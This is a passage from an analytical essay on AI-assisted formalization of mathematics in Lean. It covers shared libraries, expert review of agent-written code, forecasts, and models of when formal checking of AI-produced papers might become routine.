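| 20 | 91,000 |
| 100 | 45,000 |

Twenty papers that each build their own class field theory need 24 million lines in total. If they share it, they need 1.8 million.

Code that twenty papers can use takes more work to write than code for one paper. If it takes r times as much, sharing it takes less work than writing twenty private versions as long as r is below 20. A careful library can therefore take a lot of work to write and still reduce the total, but only in areas where many papers need the same things.

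Nobody knows how large n usually is. In the roughly 250 *Annals* papers that Buzzard's team checked, it was below 20 for every missing object. But those papers are a tiny sample of the literature, so n should be larger across all of mathematics. In a narrow field, n can be high even for a small set of papers. For example, 19 optimization papers use the Paper2Lean team's supporting library, which works out to about 2,500 lines of library code per paper.

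### The argument over formalizing everything

Asher wants mathematicians to build the infrastructure once, by formalizing all known mathematics, starting now. The Fermat, unit-distance and sphere-packing projects each rebuilt background theory separately, in incompatible forms. Asher supports the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Lichtman compares to the Human Genome Project. Universities, AI laboratories, philanthropists and governments would build one public library, with a single definition of each concept and a link from each formal statement to the original.

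Lichtman expects this to take about 10 billion lines of Lean, or 4,000 times the size of Mathlib. That would cost $1.6 billion at the estimated list price of the Fermat proof (about 16 cents a line), or $26 million at the price of the bandit textbook on Prove2Me (about a quarter of a cent a line). Compiling it at the speed of the Fermat proof would take a 96-core machine about six months. Asher acknowledges that Lean isn't ready for this and would need distributed builds, shared caches and automated maintenance.

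Avigad and colleagues also want nearly all of mathematics formalized, but they object to doing it as quickly as possible. According to Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, they think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years. They want a non-profit platform that mathematicians control, and published standards that nobody relaxes in the hope of fixing bad code later.

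Their most controversial claim is that a poor formalization of existing results is worse than none. They argue that a formal version of a theorem nobody doubts is valuable only for what people can do with it, such as generalizing it or connecting it to other fields. They fear that a huge library nobody uses would waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and make a second attempt hard to start.

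They offer the sphere-packing project as evidence. Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions, and a group of mathematicians was formalizing her proof. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. produced its own formalization with AI. The group tried to clean up the company's code, decided it wasn't worth the effort, and wrote a new version instead, still with a lot of help from AI.

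This is good evidence that code can compile and still be useless to people building a library. It is weaker evidence that the code did harm, because the group carried on. Buzzard is also continuing his own Fermat project after Anthropic's proof.

Machine-written code is more likely to do harm by discouraging people. Baez (2026) relays a complaint from Patrick Massot, an experienced Lean formalizer, that AI companies can beat careful human projects to a famous theorem with quick, messy code. If mathematicians then abandon the careful versions, the messy code is worse than none. We can't tell from two projects that survived how many others never started.

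The claim also applies much less to new AI results, whose correctness is often in doubt. Avigad and colleagues themselves say that the Lean code played a key role in establishing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Ugly code is fine for establishing a result, and the disagreement is mainly about what to do with the code afterwards.

### An expert review of finished code

Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, measured the gap between code that compiles and code that belongs in a library. Their test case was Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which is about sheaf cohomology. Sheaf cohomology attaches a group to a space for each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and these groups measure how far local information fails to fit together globally. The theorem is that, for a broad class of spaces, the groups are zero whenever n is larger than the space's dimension.

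Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement by hand, using only definitions already in Mathlib, and gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. After nine active days in March and April 2026, the agent had written about 5,000 lines with no `sorry`. One of the two authors, a Mathlib expert, then spent a week reviewing the code as if it were a contribution to a library.

The proof had the right structure, but the definitions were bad. The agent had written 62 of its own, and the reviewer considered only one of them well made. That one extended to closed sets a construction that Mathlib already had for open sets, so the agent had a good model to copy. Many of the others were unnecessary. A simplified version of one looks like this:

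```
def BelowDim (X : TopCat) (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  n < topologicalKrullDim X
```

This only gives a new name to "n is less than the dimension of X". The new name causes trouble because Lean's simplification tactic depends on how a goal is written. The tactic can use many facts about `<` but none about `BelowDim`, so it gets stuck on goals it could otherwise have solved. Another definition duplicated one in Mathlib under a long name that referred to three things unrelated to the definition.

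The agent also sometimes proved only what the rest of the proof needed, such as "if x = 0, then y = 0" when it could have shown that x = y. The weaker lemma doesn't help anyone who needs the equation for other values of x.

Ilin and Nugent turned the review into a checklist and had Claude and Codex work through it for two weeks. The same expert then reviewed the code again:

| Part of the code | After the second review |
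|---|---|
| File names and organization | Fixed |
| Theorems that were too narrow | Fixed wherever the reviewer had pointed them out, but almost nowhere else |
| Proofs | Better, but some still hard to read |
| Basic lemmas about cohomology | In one file, but nearly 800 lines long and full of special cases |
| Definitions | No noticeable improvement |

The agents did well on tasks with a clear end, such as deleting a definition or generalizing a named theorem, but badly when they had to guess what future users would want. Ilin and Nugent therefore recommend that experts spend their time on definitions and overall design, and leave narrow repairs to agents.

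This is only one theorem, and its one reviewer was also an author. The agents also date from the spring, and models have since become much better at proofs. They may also have become better at definitions, but a benchmark that counts finished proofs wouldn't show that. The project's $200 subscription also understates its cost, since the Claude tokens alone would have cost about $13,000 at list prices.

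The sphere-packing group has worked on the same problem from the human side. *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) describes the group's work as "canonising a verification" and ends with a section on automating that step. People still make most of the design decisions.

### Libraries without human reviewers

Some of the people who run Mathlib are also helping to build Tau Ceti, a separate library for AI-written code. People decide what goes into it by writing roadmaps for whole areas of mathematics, and AI agents write all the Lean. Other AI agents review each contribution, using instructions that people wrote, to look for wrong or empty statements and for proofs that only move the difficulty somewhere else. People can report problems in the code, but the agents make the fixes.

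Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions and updates itself as Mathlib changes. It won't send code to Mathlib, though Mathlib's contributors may adapt any of its code. Its founders regard curating mathematics and making it clearer as human work, so they aim only for code that is correct and reusable. Rothgang recommends the same division of labour, with Tau Ceti for people who just want a large open library and Mathlib for those who want definitions that experts have audited.

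Morrison and Johan Commelin propose a library with even looser rules, named "merely true". Any code from an approved contributor would go in automatically if it compiled with no `sorry` and no new axioms. At each new version of Lean, the library would delete the files that no longer compiled and leave agents to restore them. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman objects that large parts of the library would regularly vanish. The Fermat proof suggests the risk is real, since 19% of its files needed individual repairs after three Lean releases.

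Prove2Me has its own shared collection, Formalpedia, and some of its projects already build on earlier ones. Prove2Me's *Scaling Math Formalization* lists one such project on the speed of matrix multiplication. The number of steps to multiply two k × k matrices grows roughly like k to the power ω, and nobody knows the exact value of ω. The project aims for a later bound, ω < 2.3737, and reuses the definition of ω and much of the supporting theory from an earlier project on the 1990 bound, ω < 2.375477. In the cost model, this is M/n with n = 2, and n will rise if somebody formalizes the next improvement.

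Companies are also building libraries. In November 2026 Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* puts it at about 16 million lines and describes it as the largest integrated, reusable library of formal mathematics ever built. Myers thought a Mathlib of that size might be enough for research across many fields, but this release covers only one, so line counts are a poor way to compare AI-written libraries with Mathlib. Judging whether the code is reusable would take expert review of the kind Ilin and Nugent carried out.

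### Does Mathlib's pace still matter for checking proofs?

Agents can now build most of what a proof needs, so a slow Mathlib no longer prevents people from checking whether a theorem is true. Anthropic's agents built the missing theory for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Class field theory stopped LeanMarathon on the unit-distance result, but it didn't stop the 1.2-million-line formalization. At the two prices per line used above, that background would cost about $3,000 or $180,000. A laboratory with an important theorem can afford either amount, but the higher one is far too much for an ordinary paper.

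Mathlib still saves agents a lot of work. Taylor, who uses AI to formalize his own papers, writes that he chose Lean mainly because Mathlib already contains so much mathematics.

The library's speed of growth matters more for the definitions in a theorem's statement, because a person has to audit those. One reading of the definitions behind the Hodge conjecture takes about 28 hours, so if ten papers each used their own version, the audits would take about 280 hours, compared with 28 if they all used one version from Mathlib.

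Only a small part of a formal project needs this treatment, about 2% of the code in Axiom's classification of finite simple groups. Mathlib's reviewers could therefore help checking most by focusing on the objects that appear in headline theorems, like those on Buzzard's *Annals* list, and leaving theory used only in proofs to AI-written libraries.

Separate libraries also make results harder to combine, as with the two definitions of a knot. If ten projects each define the same object differently, connecting all ten definitions takes at least nine proofs, each showing that two of them agree. Ilin and Nugent warn that moving results from one definition to another can be harder than starting again.

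Good code also makes theorems easier to improve. Terence Tao and others formalized a result on sums of sets with a bound of 2K¹², where K measures how much the set grows when added to itself. As Lee recounts, another mathematician then lowered the exponent from 12 to 11 by changing one constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8, and the existing Lean code seems to have made the new proof easy to formalize. Lee's own sphere-packing group found a more direct proof of one technical step because the original would have taken so long to formalize, but an agent that can write a million lines in a few days has little reason to look for one.

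Shared definitions also become more trustworthy with use. The founders of Tau Ceti distrust AI-written definitions at first, but expect to gain confidence as people and agents prove more theorems from them and connect them to other fields. A definition written for one project and never reused doesn't get that test.

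## When will formal checking of new AI results become routine?

For the most famous AI results, formal checking is already close to routine. For ordinary AI-produced papers, the share with a formal proof could pass half by the end of 2027, but only if formal proofs multiply faster than papers do. As far as I can tell, no journal requires one yet. "Routine" means something different in each case, so each needs its own threshold:

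| Meaning of "routine" | Threshold | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories release landmark results with a formal proof | Over a full year, nine in ten landmark results have a Lean proof of the headline theorem within a month, and outsiders have compiled it | On course, but the run is only a few months old |
| Most AI-produced papers have one | More than half of the AI-produced papers posted in a quarter have a complete Lean proof of the headline theorem within three months | 35% for OpenAI's October release, and probably far less elsewhere |
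| Journals or arXiv expect one | A leading journal or arXiv asks for a Lean proof of an AI-produced theorem, or a reason for its absence | No such policy that I know of |

I chose the exact numbers. A stricter reader could also require a statement audit in the first two rows, which would make both much harder to reach.

### Landmark results

Laboratories have only very recently made a habit of formally checking their new results. Lean's list of milestones includes a Lean-verified proof about Ramsey numbers that OpenAI found in April 2026. Asher lists six landmark announcements between May and September. Three of them came with Lean code: Google DeepMind's solutions to nine Erdős problems and 44 conjectures about number sequences, OpenAI's August batch, and the Navier–Stokes result. A fourth, on unit distances, had a complete formal proof by late September.

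The fifth result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, hardly needed a formal check. The conjecture was that a map given by polynomials can be reversed whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Fortune (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge's counterexample, found with Claude, has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place. Anyone with a computer algebra system can confirm both facts.

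The sixth was OpenAI's announcement on 21 September, without details, that it had solved more than 100 open problems. A group of mathematicians asked colleagues what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group recommends that laboratories formalize proofs "as far as possible" and include a challenge file for comparator. If formalizing a paper would take too long, the laboratory should publish it and state clearly how much of it has been formalized.

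OpenAI published its 722 papers a week later. Buzzard notes on his Xena blog that OpenAI said only that a paper came with some Lean code, never that the code proved the main theorem. The recommendations ask for more than that, and labeling each paper clearly would have taken OpenAI almost no effort.

Outsiders can now confirm a famous proof quickly. When Alpöge released the Riemann hypothesis code on 20 November, Lean experts told Quanta Magazine they expected an answer within hours. The bibliography of *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) lists a verification by Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative dated the next day. If laboratories keep this up, they will pass the first threshold during 2027.

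### Ordinary papers

The second threshold is harder to measure because nobody knows how many papers AI systems produce. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 arXiv submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier. Submissions grew about 40% a year over that period, compared with about 10% a year over the previous eight years. The totals cover every subject on arXiv and mix human work with AI work, so they show that growth sped up but not how much AI-produced mathematics contributed.

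Counting AI-produced papers properly means reading them. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes opening every new submission in two arXiv categories for a week in September to see whether it had a statement about AI use. This method misses authors who don't disclose their use of AI. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure compulsory. That would also help in estimating what share of AI-produced papers are formally checked. Authors who hide an AI system's role are probably also less likely to supply Lean code, so leaving out their papers makes that share look too high.

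Formal proofs are becoming easier to count. In August, Tao announced a registry for them (*Palomar*, 2026) and compared it roughly to a preprint server. A submission points to a fixed version of a Lean project containing a challenge file, a proof and a description in ordinary language. Comparator checks the proof against the challenge file, and a language model judges whether the description matches the formal statement. Tao stresses that this falls well short of peer review.

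The first entry in the Palomar registry dates from 13 August, and an entry from 4 December is numbered 89. If the numbers run consecutively, the registry has grown by about 24 entries a month, which is tiny compared with arXiv's total. OpenAI's October release alone included Lean code for 290 papers, so most formal proofs evidently never reach the registry.

Mathematicians are also starting to check their own papers. Taylor writes that more than a dozen people in his research community have done so since the spring, although he found it hard to convince anyone in March. This is a good start for one specialty, but his community had the help of a Lean course, an enthusiastic teacher and its own library.

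### What journals, arXiv and funders ask for

arXiv has responded to the flood by limiting how much each person may submit. Boboris describes the limit, in force since 1 October, as a stopgap while arXiv works out better practice and improves its moderation tools. It reduces the number of papers and does nothing to check the ones that remain.

Mathematical organizations have been cautious about formal proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, warns that formalizations, like written proofs, can mislead, because errors can arise in translating between code and human concepts. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's account of the meeting, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), recommends that formal proof "supplement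 existing mathematical practice" and that authors understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for them, with or without a formal check.

Some funders pay for formalization. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* supports the work of Buzzard's team on recent theorems, and Britain's EPSRC pays for his Fermat project. But I know of no funder that makes a Lean proof a condition of an ordinary mathematics grant.

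A journal that required full Lean proofs today would exclude whole fields. Buzzard's team has managed to state only about a fifth of the recent *Annals* theorems in Lean, let alone prove them. I would be surprised if a leading general journal made full Lean proofs compulsory before 2029. Such a journal is much more likely to require a line listing which theorems have a formal proof, as the September recommendations propose for laboratories, because that would exclude nobody.

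### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts in this area have a mixed record, and the errors depend on what people were forecasting. The table includes two forecasts by Buzzard. One is the five-year schedule for his Fermat project, which he describes on Xena, though a schedule in a grant is more a promise than a prediction. The other is a reply about formal theorem statements in *a-dataset-of-modern-formalized-theorem-statements*, a forum thread started by Ilin (2025). Armstrong recalls what he expected in April. Shafto gave a timeline of "ages" of AI mathematics in *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, a February 2026 talk at the Topos Institute. He manages a research programme on AI and mathematics at DARPA, the US defence research agency, so he has a stake in fast progress.

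The other forecasts come from Manifold, a market where people bet play money, and Metaculus, which combines its users' estimates. Manifold's questions include *Will an AI be able to convert recent mathematical results*, *Which theorems will be formally proven in Lean* and *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026?*. The relevant Metaculus question is *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

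| Forecast | About | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzard, 2024: reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to 1980s results within five years | Proof | Anthropic's agents proved all of it in August 2026 | About three years too slow |
| Manifold, September 2024: 15% that AI formalizes five recent results by 2025 | Proofs | It didn't happen, as far as I know | Right to be doubtful |
| Manifold, October 2025: 78% that Fermat's Last Theorem has a Lean proof by the end of 2028 | Proof | August 2026 | Right, with two years to spare |
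| Buzzard, December 2025: a substantial set of formal statements in "maybe" another year | Definitions | 50 statements by August 2026 | About right |
| Shafto, February 2026: a "Millennium prize age", apparently in 2027–2028 | Finding proofs | OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026 | At least a few months too slow |
| Armstrong, April 2026: would not be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year | Proofs | He was doing it by September | At least three months too slow |
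| Manifold, May 2026: 9% that Fermat's Last Theorem is in Mathlib by the end of 2026 | Library | No sign of it | Apparently right |
| Metaculus, June 2026: an AI system solves a Millennium problem and a journal publishes it, median December 2035 | Finding proofs and publishing | Solved in September 2026, journal still to come | Probably years too slow |

Most of the forecasts about proofs predicted dates that were too late, while the two about definitions and libraries were roughly right. Fermat's Last Theorem is the clearest example. Traders expected the Lean proof to take until 2028, and it arrived in 2026. They also doubted that anyone would merge it into Mathlib this year, and Anthropic itself says the code isn't suitable for merging. Buzzard's additions to Mathlib are still unfinished.

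I would not read too much into eight forecasts. Armstrong mentioned his expectation because it turned out wrong, and people rarely write essays about forecasts that turned out right. By contrast, a bet on rapid automation in the 2024 market would have lost, since, as Asher recalls, a single serious theorem was still a multi-year human project then. The pace changed in the spring of 2026, and anyone extrapolating from the previous few years would have missed it.

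Christian Szegedy, a Google researcher, is often mentioned as an early believer in AI mathematicians. According to Fortune, he warned of a "supermathematician" about five years ago. He didn't say when it would arrive, so the prediction can't be scored, and it was about finding proofs rather than checking them.

Shafto's talk also lists four challenges for automatic formalization, without dates. The first is to make sure the formal version means the same as the original. The second is to fill in the steps that authors leave out. His example is a theorem that needed 39 formal definitions and lemmas, although the whole paper had only 19. The third is to confirm that the proof really proves the theorem, and the fourth is to turn formal proofs back into something people can read. AI agents have since made great progress on the second, and comparator handles most of the third. The first still needs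 people, and Alpöge's unpublished pages on the Riemann hypothesis show that the fourth is still hard.

### What forecasters expect now

I know of no prediction market on when formal checking will become routine. The closest is the Metaculus question *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs*, on whether an AI system will be able to convert arbitrary proofs from the literature into checkable form before 2030. In December 2024, its 127 forecasters put the probability at 85%. AI agents had not yet formalized any of the large projects described above, so the figure would presumably be higher today.

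Manifold has a more precise version, which resolves to yes if an AI system can formalize at least 75% of the proofs that appear in arXiv's mathematics categories in 2029. The market's creator clarified that each formalization must include the statement and be faithful to the original proof (Manifold). An AI system that proved every theorem in Lean by its own methods could therefore fail the test, even though formal checking would by then be a routine way to establish whether theorems are true.

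Both questions are about what an AI system *can* do. Routine checking also requires someone to pay for it and someone to read the statements, which neither question covers.

Experts have mostly avoided giving dates. Buzzard wrote in September that formalization of modern research "on the fly" would come "in the future", and that it would ultimately make refereeing far less painful. Tao's announcement of Palomar contains no forecast. Avigad and colleagues, however, estimate that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, or by about late 2029. Their estimate is for formalizing existing mathematics properly, so checking new AI results could become routine sooner or later than that.

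Asher expects mathematicians to work formally from the start as Lean code becomes easy to write. He also draws a trend line from the largest AI formalizations so far towards 10 billion lines of Lean, but labels it illustrative and says nobody has established the date.

Companies that sell formal verification stand to gain if it becomes standard. According to Asher, Harmonic raised $120 million in 2025 and Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026. Lean's milestone list also records $27 million raised by a newcomer, Pramaana Labs. These investments show that investors expect a market, but they are little evidence of when mathematicians will formalize ordinary papers, which few people will pay a company to check.

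### A simple backlog model

*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) compares the rate at which new mathematics grows, δ, with the rate at which formal libraries grow, ε. As far as Kontorovich could tell, δ was larger, so formalization would never catch up unless automation sped it up. That automation now exists, so we can ask how much faster it has to be.

Let A be the number of AI-produced papers that appear each month and F the number whose headline theorem gets a formal proof. The backlog then grows by A − F a month, and the checked share of new work is F/A. Suppose that papers multiply by a factor a each year and formal proofs by a factor f. Starting from 35%, the checked share after t years is:

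checked share = 35% × (f/a)ᵗ

The table starts at the end of 2026 with 100 papers and 35 formal proofs a month and no backlog. The 100 is arbitrary, and the shares would be the same for any other number.

| Papers per year | Formal proofs per year | Share, end of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Backlog, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | Double | 35% | 35% | 35% | 16,900 |
| Triple | Double | 23% | 16% | 7% | 78,300 |
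| Grow by 40% | Double | 50% | 71% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Double | Triple | 53% | 79% | 100% | None |

In the first row, formalization gets sixteen times faster in four years, but the share of papers checked stays the same because the number of papers also grows sixteenfold. Over that time, almost 17,000 unchecked papers accumulate. The change in the share depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates, so news that AI systems have become much better at Lean is of little use for predicting it without knowing how fast the number of papers is growing.

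In the last row, the backlog still grows for about two and a half years, peaks at around 2,500 papers in mid-2029, and disappears a year later. By 2028, four in five new papers would have a formal proof, but anyone who looked only at the backlog would conclude that formal checking was falling behind.

We have very little data on the real growth rates. The 40% in the third row is arXiv's recent growth across all subjects, which is probably too low for AI-produced papers. OpenAI's output between August and October fits the second row better, since its papers grew in number much faster than its formal proofs. But the number of papers depends heavily on when a laboratory publishes. One release can triple a month's total, so the shares are only worth computing over a quarter or more.

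I lean towards the last two rows for laboratory releases because OpenAI apparently published before its formalizations were finished, token prices are falling, and the models keep getting better at Lean. If those rows are right, the share for papers from laboratories will pass half in late 2027 or early 2028. Individuals with one subscription have less computing power and less to lose from an unverified claim, and they would start from a share well below 35%. If their share is 10% today and formal proofs triple each year while papers double, they would reach half in about four years.

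### When statement audits become the limit

A formal proof counts for much less if nobody has read the statement it proves. Let H be the number of formal statements that people can audit each month. The share of new papers that are both formalized and audited is the smaller of F and H, divided by A.

Suppose H stays at 50 a month. At five hours per audit, that is the work of about two people. At first this is more than enough for 35 formal proofs, but in every row of the table F passes 50 within about six months. After that, extra formal proofs add nothing to the audited share, which depends only on the number of papers:

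| Papers per year | Audited share, end of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow by 40% | 36% | 26% | 13% |
| Double | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| Triple | 17% | 6% | 0.6% |

Tripling the number of formal proofs every year now gives no better result than doubling it. By the end of 2030, every new paper would have a formal proof, and people would have audited one in 32 of those proofs.

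DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think something like routine formal checking is bound to happen. Nearly fifty years ago they argued, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and using it, and that a formal proof can't replace that process. They call OpenAI's October release industrial pollution and expect it to overwhelm the limited supply of human attention.

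Their argument is stronger for understanding than for auditing. Understanding a 62-page proof can take weeks, while an auditor may need to read only a few lines of Lean and some definitions. The supply of auditors also isn't really fixed. If papers start at 100 a month and double every year, auditing all of them at the end of 2030 would take about 60 people working full-time. If they start at 722 a month, it would take about 430. Mathematics has enough people for that, especially if ten hours of classes are enough to learn to read Lean, but auditing is nobody's job. The Harvard report recommends that universities count formalization work in hiring and promotion, which would help.

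Software may also take over part of the audit. If a language model like Palomar's caught nearly every wrong statement, people could audit only important papers and random samples. But Paper2Lean's checking agent missed an empty theorem, so someone should first test these models on planted errors.

Not every paper is worth checking formally. Mathematicians could wait to check a theorem until somebody wants to use it. Close to 100% of the papers that anyone relies on could then be checked, even though only a small share of all papers would be. I think this is the most likely outcome, and it would be a good one as long as people clearly mark the unchecked results.

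### What would prove each scenario wrong

Each scenario depends on one main assumption, and events in 2027 could refute most of them:

| Scenario | Assumption that carries it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The share stays at 35% | Better models find proofs and write Lean at equally improving rates | The next large release has a share below 25% or above 50% after three months |
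| Papers pull ahead | Laboratories publish as soon as they have a written proof and leave Lean for later | Most of the 432 October papers without Lean code get formal proofs by mid-2027, and new releases arrive with more |
| Papers grow by only 40% a year | Submission limits and authors' time hold down the number of papers | Laboratories bypass arXiv and post thousands of papers in their own repositories |
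| Formal proofs pull ahead | The cost per paper keeps falling, and projects reuse each other's background theory | The same few fields still lack formal proofs at the end of 2027, or every project still rebuilds its own background |
| Audits become the limit | The number of people who audit statements hardly grows | Published counts of audited statements grow as fast as papers, or AI auditors catch nearly all planted errors in a blind test |

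The model also depends on people continuing to want formal proofs. A blog post from February 2026, *Forward looking*, predicts that by the end of this year AI systems will check ordinary written proofs better than the median professional mathematician, without Lean. If AI can referee a paper for a few dollars and is nearly always right, many mathematicians may not bother with a formal proof that costs hundreds, and F could level off well below A.

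Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. He would much rather have a system that produced ten papers a year with formal proofs whose statements he could read himself. OpenAI's October release resembles the first system. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn or repaired 17 proofs, equal to roughly 2% of the number of papers.

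An AI referee would lower that error rate but not to zero, and errors matter more when later papers build on earlier ones. If a result depends on 50 others and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 50 are right is about 61%. With an error rate of 0.01%, it is 99.5%. So the demand for formal proofs depends on how good AI referees become and how long the chains of AI-produced results get. Theorems on which hundreds of later papers rest will need to be checked in Lean, though a paper that nobody builds on can probably do without it.
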